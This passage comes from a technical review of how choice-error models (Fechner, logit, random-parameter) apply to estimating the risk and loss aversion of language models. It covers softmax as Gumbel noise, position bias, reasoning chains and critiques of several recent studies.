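So if A's λ is k times B's, and both have the same F, A always chooses the safer option at least as often as B. The condition does not rule out reversals at other noise levels. A very noisy A could gamble more often than B, but this would be due to the noise rather than the utility function.

CRRA fails the test because its ratio keeps growing with the payoff. For Anne and Bob, the ratio is 0.375√m at a payoff of m dollars, which is 3.75 at $100 and 375 at $1 million. CARA fails because its ratio grows exponentially. Expo-power utility, a common generalisation of CARA, also fails.

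In one family that passes, every agent has a CRRA utility function with the same r but applies it to W + m instead of m, where W is the wealth the agent already counts as its own. Agents with a lower W are more risk-averse. (Economists call this equicautious HARA utility, short for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion.) The other families that pass are weighted averages of two fixed CARA functions or two fixed CRRA functions, where a more risk-averse agent puts more weight on the more risk-averse function. With r = 0 and r = 2 as the fixed CRRA functions, the utility difference between X and Y falls linearly from 1.90 to −0.70 as the weight on r = 2 rises from 0 to 1.

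These families also avoid reversals on menus with three or more options, where a random-parameter model can produce them. In one of Sung and Wincelberg's examples, a less risk-averse agent always takes the middle option, while a more risk-averse agent takes the safest and riskiest equally often and so faces more risk overall. The example depends on payoffs with a one-in-100,000 chance, so it shows a possible problem rather than a common one.

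The new families also have drawbacks. A researcher who averages two CRRA functions has to choose them in advance, and the average cannot represent an agent more risk-averse than both. Its relative risk aversion also falls as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues found the opposite for Claude Opus 5, whose implied r rose from about 0.4 on $10 gambles to about 1.1 on $10 million gambles. The wealth-based family could reproduce both figures with r = 1.1 and a W of about $17.50, although almost any two-parameter family can fit two points. Sung and Wincelberg prove that the new families avoid built-in reversals but do not fit the families to data.

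### Do the two results conflict?

Conte and Hey conclude that non-monotonicity does no harm if the researcher estimates λ properly. Sung and Wincelberg conclude that no choice of λ can remove it. Both conclusions can be right, because Conte and Hey consider estimating r from a given set of menus, while Sung and Wincelberg consider comparing agents and predicting their choices on new menus.

Suppose Anne and Bob follow the probit model, and a researcher sees only the tripled menus. Bob chooses the safe option more often on all three. Yet with enough answers and a free λ for each agent, the researcher will still estimate an r of 0.8 for Anne and 0.3 for Bob, because their choices vary differently across the menus. The estimates are correct, but the agent with the higher r is no longer the one who behaves more cautiously.

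Now suppose that the probit model is wrong about stakes, and that tripling the payoffs doesn't change how either agent chooses. A researcher who fits the model separately at each payoff level will find the same r at both, as Conte and Hey's scaling argument implies. Only the estimates of λ will change, falling by a factor of 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. So when all the payoffs change together, the sensitivity to stakes that Sung and Wincelberg warn about affects the estimates of λ but not of r. The researcher goes wrong only by using the old λ at the new stakes, which would predict that Bob chooses $24 over the coin flip 65% of the time instead of 57%.

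The two results also agree on when reversals are impossible. Anne's λ is 1.41 times Bob's, and the curvature ratio 0.375√m stays below 1.41 for payoffs up to about $14. On any menu with payoffs in that range, Anne chooses the safer option at least as often as Bob. If payoffs went up to $100, her λ would have to be 3.75 times his to guarantee this. Under CRRA, reversals can therefore be avoided on a limited range of payoffs if Anne's λ is high enough relative to Bob's, and they are unavoidable only when payoffs have no upper limit.

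Letting λ change with the stakes would stop reversals like those in the table, but not all reversals. Sung and Wincelberg construct noise for two agents with r above 1 so that multiplying every payoff by the same number never changes a choice probability. Their theorem still guarantees a reversal on some other menu, though it may be small.

The assumption about λ matters most when the stakes change greatly, as when someone trains a language model on small gambles and hopes it will be cautious with enormous ones. Suppose Bob chooses between a sure $8 million and a coin flip for $4 million or $12 million, a million times the stakes of his first menu. With the same λ, he would almost always choose the safe option. If his noise grew in proportion to his utility differences, he would choose it 57% of the time. Both predictions use the same r, and his choices at the original stakes fit both equally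 well.

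## Where does the randomness in a language model's choices come from?

Economists who study people see only their choices, so they have to guess what kind of error makes some of them inconsistent. A language model is easier to inspect because the last step of its answer uses the logit model, a known formula with known noise, to turn internal scores into a word. But this step is only one of several reasons a model gives different answers to the same menu, and some of the others are not random.

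| Source of variation | If the researcher repeats exactly the same prompt |
|---|---|
| Token sampling | Answers vary at random, with probabilities that depend on the model's scores and the temperature |
| Chains of reasoning | Answers vary at random, because the model samples every word of its reasoning |
| Serving (the hardware and software that run the model) | Answers vary slightly and unpredictably |
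| Position and label of the options | No variation |
| Wording of the prompt | No variation |

The order of the options, their labels and the wording of the question systematically affect a model's choices. These effects look like noise only when a researcher shuffles the options or rewords the question and then pools the answers.

### One-token answers follow a logit model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Computer scientists call these scores logits, which is confusing here, because a logit is a score and the logit model is an error model. A rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

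P(i) = exp(u_i/τ)/Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

where u_i is the logit of token i, τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model has to answer a menu with a single letter, A or B. Among the answers that are valid, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)).

This is the logit model with the two scores in place of utilities and 1/τ in place of λ. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the model picks A 88% of the time at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 2 and 98% at τ = 0.5.

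Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is also equivalent to adding random noise to each score and picking the highest total. Let the total for token i be u_i + τε_i, where each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below z is exp(−e^(−z)). For a given ε_i, token i beats token j if ε_j is below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. The probability of beating every other token is therefore a product of terms of the form

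exp(−e^(−ε_i) × e^((u_j − u_i)/τ)).

To allow for all possible values of ε_i, we multiply this product by the density of ε_i and integrate. Substituting t = e^(−ε_i) reduces the integral to

∫ e^(−Kt) dt = 1/K, with K = Σ_j e^((u_j − u_i)/τ),

where t runs from zero to infinity. And 1/K is the softmax probability of token i. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) uses the same result and puts it more simply: the scale of the noise is the temperature.

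The computer usually calculates the probabilities and draws one random number rather than adding Gumbel noise, but the answers have the same distribution either way. The result also requires every token to stay available. Many services offer a setting called top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. With top-p at 0.9, an option with a 5% chance can disappear, so Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1.

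### What the equivalence leaves open

The proof shows that a language model's choices follow its scores, but not that the scores follow a utility function over payoffs. It would also hold for a model that always scored the first option 2 higher than the second, whatever the gambles. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a language model is a Fechner agent or that researchers should fit it with logit.

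Softmax sampling is as consistent with the Fechner model's rivals as with the Fechner model itself. When an agent chooses between lottery X ($60 with probability 0.1, otherwise $1) and a sure amount, the gap is the score for X minus the score for the sure amount. If the gap is always proportional to the difference in utility, the choices follow a Fechner model. If it is always proportional to r* − r, the crossover minus the agent's own risk aversion, the choices follow the logistic random-parameter formula exactly. If it is always +0.85 when the agent prefers X and −0.85 when it doesn't, the agent has a trembling hand with e = 0.3 at τ = 1. All three agents sample their answers in the same way and differ only in how the gap changes from menu to menu, which a researcher has to find out by experiment.

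Buchanan and Foster are explicit that they need a further assumption, which is that

u_i = κV_i + ζ.

V_i is the utility of option i, κ is a scale that is the same for every menu, and ζ is a constant that all the tokens on a menu share, so it cancels out. The precision λ of the resulting logit model is κ/τ.

Choices alone reveal only this ratio. A model with κ = 1 at τ = 2 chooses exactly like one with κ = 0.5 at τ = 1. A researcher who sets the temperature can calculate κ from λ, but some commercial services don't accept a temperature setting. Not knowing τ doesn't affect the estimate of risk aversion, because a change in τ rescales every gap by the same factor. Buchanan and Foster recommend checking this by repeating the experiment at another temperature. The estimate of λ should change in proportion to 1/τ, and the risk coefficient should stay the same.

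As τ approaches zero, λ grows without limit and the model always picks the option with the higher score. The likelihood then keeps rising with λ, so λ has no finite estimate, and the choices only narrow r to the range between two crossovers. Researchers sometimes set the temperature to zero to remove noise, but they also lose the information about how strong each preference is, unless they can read the scores.

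Very high temperatures are not much use either, because they also make irrelevant tokens more likely. In an experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), 13% of replies from Google's Gemma 4 31B were invalid at τ = 2, and 15% of replies from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B were invalid at τ = 1.5.

### Why temperature zero isn't quite deterministic

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt sometimes gets a different answer. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding is only part of the cause. Each calculation may be repeatable, but a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. According to Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a user's answer can therefore depend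 on who else is using the server. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of processors and the numerical precision also change what reasoning models write at temperature zero.

Serving noise affects a choice most near indifference. A small change d in the gap between two scores changes the choice probability by about p(1 − p)d/τ. At τ = 1, a change of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points but a probability of 99% by only 0.1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several processors and found a negligible effect at probabilities near 0 and 1 and a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. Serving noise therefore behaves like Fechner noise with a very high λ, and it is usually too small to matter much. When *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) repeated benchmark questions word for word at temperature zero,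 pairs of answers differed in correctness 0.2–4.9% of the time.

### Systematic effects that look like noise

Foster's experiment shows that pooling replies across option orders can mislead. In the game, asymmetric matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions without seeing the other's choice. In one version, Top pays $400 or $100 and Bottom pays $100 or $200, depending on what the other player does. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning at τ = 1, chose Top in all 240 replies to prompts that listed Top first and in none of the 240 replies to prompts that listed it second. The pooled share of Top choices is exactly 50%, the share game theory prescribes, even though the model did not randomise.

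An action's label, as well as its position, can affect how often a model chooses it. In the same game, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

Shuffling the order of the options and pooling the answers stops position bias from favouring either option, but it makes the bias look like noise. Suppose the payoffs raise a model's score for Y by 1 relative to X, and being listed first raises an option's score by 3. At τ = 1, the model picks Y 98% of the time when Y is first and 12% of the time when Y is second. The pooled share is 55%, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.2. A researcher who fitted a logit model to the pooled share would therefore underestimate the agent's precision by a factor of five.

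Buchanan and Foster avoid this by presenting every menu twice, with the options swapped the second time. If Δu is the score for A minus the score for B, the corrected gap is

Δz = ½[Δu − Δu_mirror].

In the example, Δu is 4 when Y is option A. In the mirrored menu, X is option A and Δu is 3 − 1 = 2. Half the difference between these values is 1, which is the preference, and half their sum is 3, which is the bias. The method works even if the bias differs from menu to menu, as long as it is the same in both versions of a menu. It fails if the bias depends on which option comes first, for instance if a model favours the first option more strongly when that option is safe. It also can't separate a bias toward the letter A from a bias toward the first position, but removing both together is enough for estimating risk aversion.

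Rewording the question can also change a model's answer, sometimes more often than sampling noise does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found that two answers disagreed more often when they came from equivalent wordings of a question than when they came from the same wording. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models which of two items they preferred. Wording typically accounted for 1–20% of the variance in how often an item won, which for nearly every model was significantly more than sampling noise could explain.

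Repeating one prompt a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of how the model responds to that wording, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that using more wordings averages out the differences between them, but the effects of other choices, such as the temperature, remain in the result unless the researcher varies those too.

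### Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster studied twelve models that answered without reasoning. They could read the scores directly for the seven open-weight models, and they estimated the preferences of the five commercial models from sampled choices.

Each menu offered two annual portfolios, described only by expected return (2–18%) and standard deviation (10–55%). The prompt ended with "I choose Option" so that the next token would be the answer. Without such an ending, the first token of a reply can be mistaken for a choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", in which "A" is only an article.

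With only a mean and a standard deviation, a researcher can't calculate expected utility under CRRA. Buchanan and Foster instead use quadratic utility, x − βx² for a return of x percent. Its average is

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. A positive β means risk aversion. They chose this form because of the non-monotonicity that Apesteguia and Ballester had found. The utility difference between two portfolios is Δμ − βΔR, a straight line in β, so for a fixed κ the predicted chance of choosing the portfolio with the larger R always falls as β rises. Quadratic utility also passes Sung and Wincelberg's curvature test, since the ratio of two agents' second derivatives is the same at every payoff. Its main drawback is that utility peaks at a return of 1/(2β) and then declines. For the highest β in the study the peak is at 44%, and portfolios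 with a standard deviation of 55% would often return more than that.

For the open-weight models, the estimates come from an ordinary regression of the corrected gap Δz on Δμ and ΔR over 680 pairs of mirrored menus. The coefficient on Δμ is κ, and β is the negative of the coefficient on ΔR divided by κ. For the commercial models, Buchanan and Foster presented 400 menus and their mirrors 20 times each at τ = 1 and fitted a logit model to the choices.

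#### Six tests of consistency

Before β was estimated, each model's choices were tested to see whether they were consistent enough to describe with a utility function. Each consistency index runs from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a score of 1 means | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The portfolio with the higher return and lower risk always gets more than half the probability | 1.000 throughout |
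| Continuity | Preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 throughout |
| Transitivity | Rankings of three portfolios never form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Label symmetry | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices | 0.000–0.836 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

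The perfect score on dominance doesn't require the model to choose the better portfolio reliably. The estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B imply that, position bias aside, it would about 46% of the time choose a portfolio with an 8% return and a 25% standard deviation over one with a 10% return and a 20% standard deviation.

The low scores on irrelevant alternatives are consistent with the proof that the models follow a logit model. In a logit model, a third option doesn't affect the odds between the other two if their scores stay the same. But adding an option changes the prompt, and the language model then computes new scores for all of them. The lowest score on irrelevant alternatives, for Gemma 4 31B, corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. The choice at the last step is still exactly logit, but the assumption that an option's score depends only on its own return and risk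 is false.

Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position can decide a model's choice even when the two portfolios differ. They counted how often an open-weight model picked the same position in both versions of a mirrored pair, so that position decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 pairs in which one portfolio dominated the other, but it happened in 14% of pairs that offered more return for more risk and in 42% of pairs with equal estimated utility. The last two kinds of menu are the ones that reveal a risk attitude. These results contradict the main text, which says that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the two portfolios are the same.

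#### The estimates

All twelve estimates of β are positive and statistically significant. The measure of fit is R² for the first seven models and pseudo-R² for the other five, and the two are not comparable.

| Model | κ | β | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 | 0.889 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 | 0.977 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.897 |
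| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.008 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 | 0.939 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 | 0.634 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 | 0.425 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 | 0.750 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 | 0.886 |

These differences in β are large. Starting from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, Qwen 3 8B would accept a rise in the standard deviation to 40% if the return rose to about 12.3%. Ministral 3 8B would need a return of about 22.6%. If the portfolio is all the agent's wealth, the two models' values of β correspond to CRRA coefficients of about 0.6 and 2.3 near a return of zero.

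The differences in κ are much larger, and they affect behaviour just as much. The estimates imply that, given two portfolios with the same expected return but standard deviations of 20% and 30%, Gemma 4 31B would choose the riskier one about 4% of the time and Ministral about 36% of the time. Someone who ranked the two models by counting safe choices would wrongly conclude that Gemma is more risk-averse, when Ministral's β is two and a half times higher.

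The prompt's wording and format also affect β. Buchanan and Foster repeated the open-weight estimates with two other prompts. For Gemma 4 31B, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.0091 with the main prompt, 0.0058 with a reworded one and 0.0002 with one that presented the portfolios in a compact table. The change of format moved Llama from the second most risk-averse of the seven models to the least.

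#### What the residual means

When people make choices in an experiment, the part that a theory fails to explain is a mixture of randomness and misspecification, meaning mistakes in the theory. Reading a language model's scores directly removes almost all of the randomness, because the scores for a given prompt are the same each time apart from the tiny effects of serving. The unexplained part is therefore misspecification, as Buchanan and Foster point out. An R² of 0.89 means that 11% of the variance in the gaps comes from something other than μ − βR, and collecting more answers would not reduce it.

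Part of the error probably comes from assuming that κ is constant. Buchanan and Foster chose menus with large differences in return and risk because these give more precise estimates. When they drew menus at random instead, the estimates of β changed little, but κ rose for all seven models, by 7–47%. A model's scores therefore seem to grow less than proportionally with the difference in utility. R² also fell, to between 0.48 and 0.71, although some of that fall would occur even if the error were unchanged, because random menus vary less.

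Sampled choices mix this misspecification with sampling noise. If the true gaps deviated from the fitted ones with a standard deviation of 2, a logit model fitted to sampled choices at τ = 1 would underestimate κ by more than a third, and the researcher could not tell that the utility function was at fault. This may partly explain why the fit for Claude 4.6 Sonnet is only 0.425. Buchanan and Foster had to sample the OpenAI models' choices because, they report, OpenAI's service does not reveal token probabilities. However, *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, obtained them from OpenAI for GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens. Differences between log probabilities give the gaps directly, so researchers should be able to check the GPT-4o estimate.

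#### Training a known risk attitude

Buchanan and Foster also trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen β. The training moved the gap between the two labels towards κ(Δμ − βΔR) on thousands of menus, with penalties for favouring a label or reacting to a dominated third option. On new menus, the version with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and the version with a target of 0.0045 had 0.00456. R² was above 0.99 for both. (The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors the estimates miss them by about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors. The differences are too small to matter in practice.)

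This is good evidence that the method recovers a preference when the model has one of the assumed form. It is weaker evidence about the untrained models, because the training imposed the same formula that the regression then fitted. The comparison is still informative, because the regression left less than 1% of the variance unexplained for the trained models and 2–11% for the untrained ones.

### Agents that reason first

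An agent that reasons before it answers writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before the one that states its choice. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over possible chains of reasoning:

P(answer) = Σ P(chain) × P(answer given chain).

Softmax still governs each token, but the choice probabilities summed over chains of thought do not generally follow a logit model with the temperature as its noise scale. Suppose that in 30% of its chains an agent compares expected values and picks X, while in the other 70% it focuses on X's 90% chance of paying only $1 and picks Y, the sure $5. The choice is practically certain by the end of each chain, so the agent picks X 30% of the time even though it is never close to indifferent.

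This agent behaves much like a random-parameter agent that draws its risk aversion once per chain. It never takes $5 over $6, because both lines of reasoning favour the $6, and it always prefers a sure $20 to X. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change its behaviour. The match is inexact because a line of reasoning need not correspond to any value of r. Chains can also contain arithmetic errors, which would look more like trembles.

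Lowering the temperature makes the more likely option even more likely when the model answers in one token, but when it reasons first, lowering the temperature can change which option is more likely. For example, suppose a chain of reasoning can begin in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1, and the first leads to X while the other two lead to Y. The agent then picks Y 60% of the time. At temperature 0 it always begins in the first way, so it always picks X.

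Several studies suggest that chains settle on an answer at particular moments, though none of them used gambles. *Forking Fast* (2026) repeatedly resampled the rest of a chain from different points. The probabilities of the final answers stayed fairly stable for long stretches and then jumped, sometimes after a single token. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), starting a chain with "Okay" or "Alright" led models to check and revise their work more, and they did better at mathematics. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, its decision to comply with a request or refuse it varied little between continuations. But Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues studied sixteen models on four benchmarks and found that the point of commitment varied widely, even for one model on one benchmark.

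Once a chain of thought has reached its conclusion, the scores for the answer mostly reflect that conclusion. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the end of the chain determined the final choice, while the relative probabilities of the other options still reflected the model's earlier leanings. Scores read at that point would therefore show a very large gap between X and Y, whether the choice was easy or difficult for the agent.

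The closest evidence from economic choices comes from Foster, who found that reasoning made the choices of six recent models more deterministic. For example, Gemma 4 31B chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of 72 versions of the prompt in which Top had the largest prize. In such cases λ has no finite estimate even at τ = 1, and almost all the remaining variation is between prompts. Listing order mattered most when the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action. All six models then chose the first-listed action at least 96% of the time in one of the two roles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found that order has almost no effect on how reasoning models choose between gambles. The two results are consistent if few of those gambles were close to a tie.

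Where choices did vary, Foster found signs of competing criteria. In a sample of 20 replies in the other role, Claude Haiku 5.5 always worked on the equilibrium first. It then chose Left in ten replies because of the players' joint earnings, and Right in the other ten, mainly because Right had more weight in the equilibrium, as we would expect if each chain drew its own criterion. But the prompts differed in their payoffs, letters and listing order, so some of the differences may be systematic, and the model's written reasons may not have determined its choices.

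One-token estimates of risk aversion do not carry over reliably. Buchanan and Foster repeated their experiment with four open-weight models that explained their reasoning first:

| Model | κ, one token | κ, with reasoning | β, one token | β, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.0091 | 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.0114 | 0.0065 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.0079 | 0.0097 |
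| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

With reasoning, all four models became more precise, but β fell by almost half for two of them and rose by about a quarter for the other two. Gemma 2 went from third most risk-averse to first. Position bias also persisted. For Llama, being the first option affected choices as much as an extra 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and about 14 points with it. Except for Qwen 3 8B, these models lacked the extensive reasoning training that recent models receive, so newer agents may well behave differently.

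An agent's memory of its earlier choices is also a problem, because the usual likelihood treats repeated answers as independent. Foster asked models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their previous choices. Five of the six switched letters in 80–99% of consecutive decisions, whereas independent choices would switch about half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. If an agent balances its choices between gambles in the same way, a 50% share of risky choices would reflect that tendency, and the researcher would have to start a new conversation for every menu to measure anything else.

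## What error models have studies of language models used, and what did they find?

Of six studies from 2025 and 2026 that estimate how language models treat risk or loss, three use some form of logit. The other three do not state an error model. None of the six fits a trembling-hand or random-parameter model.

Ge and colleagues use logit, and so does *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses ordered logit, a version for responses in several ranked categories. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports CRRA coefficients but no error model. The remaining two studies mainly report loss aversion: *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh,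 2026) and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025).

Loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, an agent values gains and losses from a starting point instead of valuing its total wealth:

v(x) = x^(1−r) for a gain, and −L(−x)^(1−r) for a loss.

L is the loss-aversion coefficient (many papers write it as λ). With r = 0 and L = 2, an agent would need a possible gain of $200 to accept an even chance of losing $100. The usual human benchmark for L is about 2.25. Prospect theory also lets the agent overweight or underweight probabilities. The coefficient γ sets the degree of this distortion, and γ = 1 means there is none. In prospect theory, r therefore describes only part of an agent's risk attitude.

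| Study | Models and temperature | Menus and repetitions | Utility and error model | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 20 models, τ = 1 | 3 pairs of gambles, as gains and as losses, 10 answers per prompt | Prospect theory, logit | r of 0.07–0.21 for seven commercial models |
| Marks and Vollberg | 9 models, τ = 0.5 requested | 90 choices between an even-odds gamble and a sure amount, 30 runs | Five value models, logit | L of 0.88–1.59 |
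| Yee and Koh | 4 models, τ from 0 to 1 | Even-odds gambles with a $100 loss, 100 simulated agents per profile | Loss aversion, no stated error model | L of 1.12–1.90, up to 3.00 with a loss-averse prompt |
| Corazzini and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, τ = 1 | 56 menus, 100 answers each | Prospect theory, least squares on certainty equivalents | r of −0.06 for gains, L of 1.54 |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o and o1-mini, τ not stated | 9 or 10 menus, majority of 3 answers | CRRA, no stated error model | r of 0.36–1.62 for GPT-4o, 0.23–0.80 for o1-mini |
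| Sun and colleagues | 6 models, τ not stated | 3 simulated tasks, 100 trials each | No utility function, ordered logit | Same ranking of five models in all three tasks |

### Loss aversion or precision?

In a menu that contains only losses, the loss-aversion coefficient L multiplies the utility of both options. A logit model then multiplies the difference in utility by the precision parameter λ, so choices depend only on the product λL. On these menus, an agent with L = 2 and λ = 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with L = 1 and λ = 2. Menus that contain only gains can reveal λ, but they help determine L only if the agent is equally precise about gains and losses. An agent that is more precise about losses but not loss-averse will still look loss-averse.

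A mixed gamble, which could bring either a gain or a loss, is more informative because L can change which option the agent prefers. Ge and colleagues used no mixed gambles, but they recognised the problem and fitted a second version of their model that drops L and has separate precisions for gains and losses.

For the 360 people who answered the same questions, the estimate of r was 0.96 in the version with L and 0.13 in the version with two precisions, although both had a reported mean squared error of 0.004. On these menus the two versions are the same model with different labels, because the precision for losses in the second is λL in the first, so they should give the same r. Either several sets of parameters fit about equally well or the fitting program failed to find the best set. Ge and colleagues instead think the confusion between L and λ distorted the first estimate.

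In the first fit, people are 66 times more sensitive to a utility difference when the payoffs are losses, but in the second they are nearly 10,000 times less sensitive. The 95% interval for r in the second fit runs from −2.59 to 0.68, so the three pairs of gambles provide very little information about the participants' curvature.

Another problem with the comparison between people and language models is that Ge and colleagues treat the 360 people as a single agent. They conclude from the low precision for losses that people are much less consistent about losses than about gains. But the pooled choices would look just as random if half the people firmly preferred one gamble and half firmly preferred the other. A language model's repeated answers all come from the same model, so its precision measures something different.

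Marks and Vollberg used mixed gambles for 30 of the 90 choices in their main experiment, and the rest offered only gains or only losses. They point out that fitting one λ to all 90 choices lets the consistency of the loss-only choices affect L. Their estimates for nine models are still fairly close to 1 and well below the human benchmark.

L can also mislead when r differs between gains and losses. Corazzini and colleagues estimated exponents of 1.062 for gains and 0.932 for losses, with L = 1.542, and concluded that Qwen needs a gain about one and a half times as large as the loss to break even. With these exponents, that is true only for a loss of one unit. If the payoffs entered the formula in the units the paper gives, the estimates imply that, at even odds, a gain of about 83 would balance a loss of 100, and a gain of about 152 would balance a loss of 200. The estimates therefore imply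 that Qwen gives losses less weight than gains over most of the tested range of 20 to 200.

Their results for gendered prompts are even harder to believe. When the prompt told Qwen to play as a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly, L fell to 0.80 in both cases. Together, the coefficients imply that Qwen would accept an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 100. The three coefficients for losses are also suspiciously round (0.800, 0.600 and 0.700) and identical for the two names, so the fitting program may have stopped at a limit or a starting value. The fall in L is therefore weak evidence that giving the model a name made it less loss-averse.

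### Choices that are too consistent to measure

Many recent models hardly vary their answers on simple gambles, so their choices often identify only a range for a parameter, even when a study reports a single number.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 is a good example. Ge and colleagues offered it these three pairs, along with versions in which the payoffs were losses:

- a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96
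- an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500
- a 10% chance of $7 or a 20% chance of $4

An agent that maximises expected payoff chooses the first option in the first two pairs and the second option in the third. GPT-5.1 almost always made the same choices. If probabilities are not distorted, these choices fit any r from about −0.24 to 0.27, because the crossovers for the three pairs are at 0.27, 0.37 and −0.24.

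Letting γ vary widens the range. The study's main estimate for GPT-5.1 is r = 0.13 with γ = 0.81, but the 95% interval for r is −0.35 to −0.28, which excludes that estimate. The version of the model with L gives r = −0.33 and γ = 1.16. Both pairs of values imply the payoff-maximising choice on all three menus, so a precise agent would choose the same way under either. The resampling that produced the interval apparently settled on one solution and the main fit on the other. The narrow interval therefore makes GPT-5.1's taste for risk look more precisely measured than it is.

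Ge and colleagues got more consistent estimates when they replaced the stated probabilities with histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs. With these histories, r for GPT-5.1 was −0.01, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.01. The two versions of the model also gave nearly the same r for the human participants, 0.02 and −0.03. This is probably because the histories were random samples, so the researchers had many slightly different menus instead of three.

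Their main finding, that the models fall into two groups, does not depend on any of these estimates because it comes from comparing choice rates directly. The choices of commercial reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-payoff maximiser, while the correlations for conversational models were below 0.5. Results from pairs of open-weight models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

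Marks and Vollberg treat an agent's choices as nearly deterministic if the fitted model predicts at least 98% of them, and they then mark L and the difference in curvature between gains and losses as unidentifiable and do not interpret them. In their second experiment, two language models decided, in three conditions each, whether to buy a stock that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. The fitted model predicted fewer than 98% of choices in only one of the six sets, which came from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 with its earlier ratings of how outcomes would feel still in the prompt.

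For that set, L was 1.007, with a 95% interval from 1.002 to 1.029. The difference from 1 is statistically significant, but it need not mean that Kimi is loss averse. The models in this experiment generally declined a gamble when it had the same expected value as the safe option. Prospect theory with equal curvature for gains and losses reproduces this pattern through an L slightly above 1. The payoffs came from a fixed list, and the smallest gain that exceeded a given loss did so by about 11%. With linear utility and no errors, every L between 1 and 1.11 therefore leads to the same choices, and the logit curve determines where in that range the estimate falls.

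The CRRA estimates for GPT-4o have a similar problem. Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini to play real survey respondents in four cities, giving each respondent's age, gender, education and income. In Sydney and Hong Kong, the respondents chose between a gamble and a sure amount on nine menus. The Sydney gamble most tempting to a cautious person paid $20 with probability 0.3 and otherwise $0.50, against a sure $1. The two options are equally attractive at r of about 1.36. For the other eight Sydney menus, that point is below 0.9.

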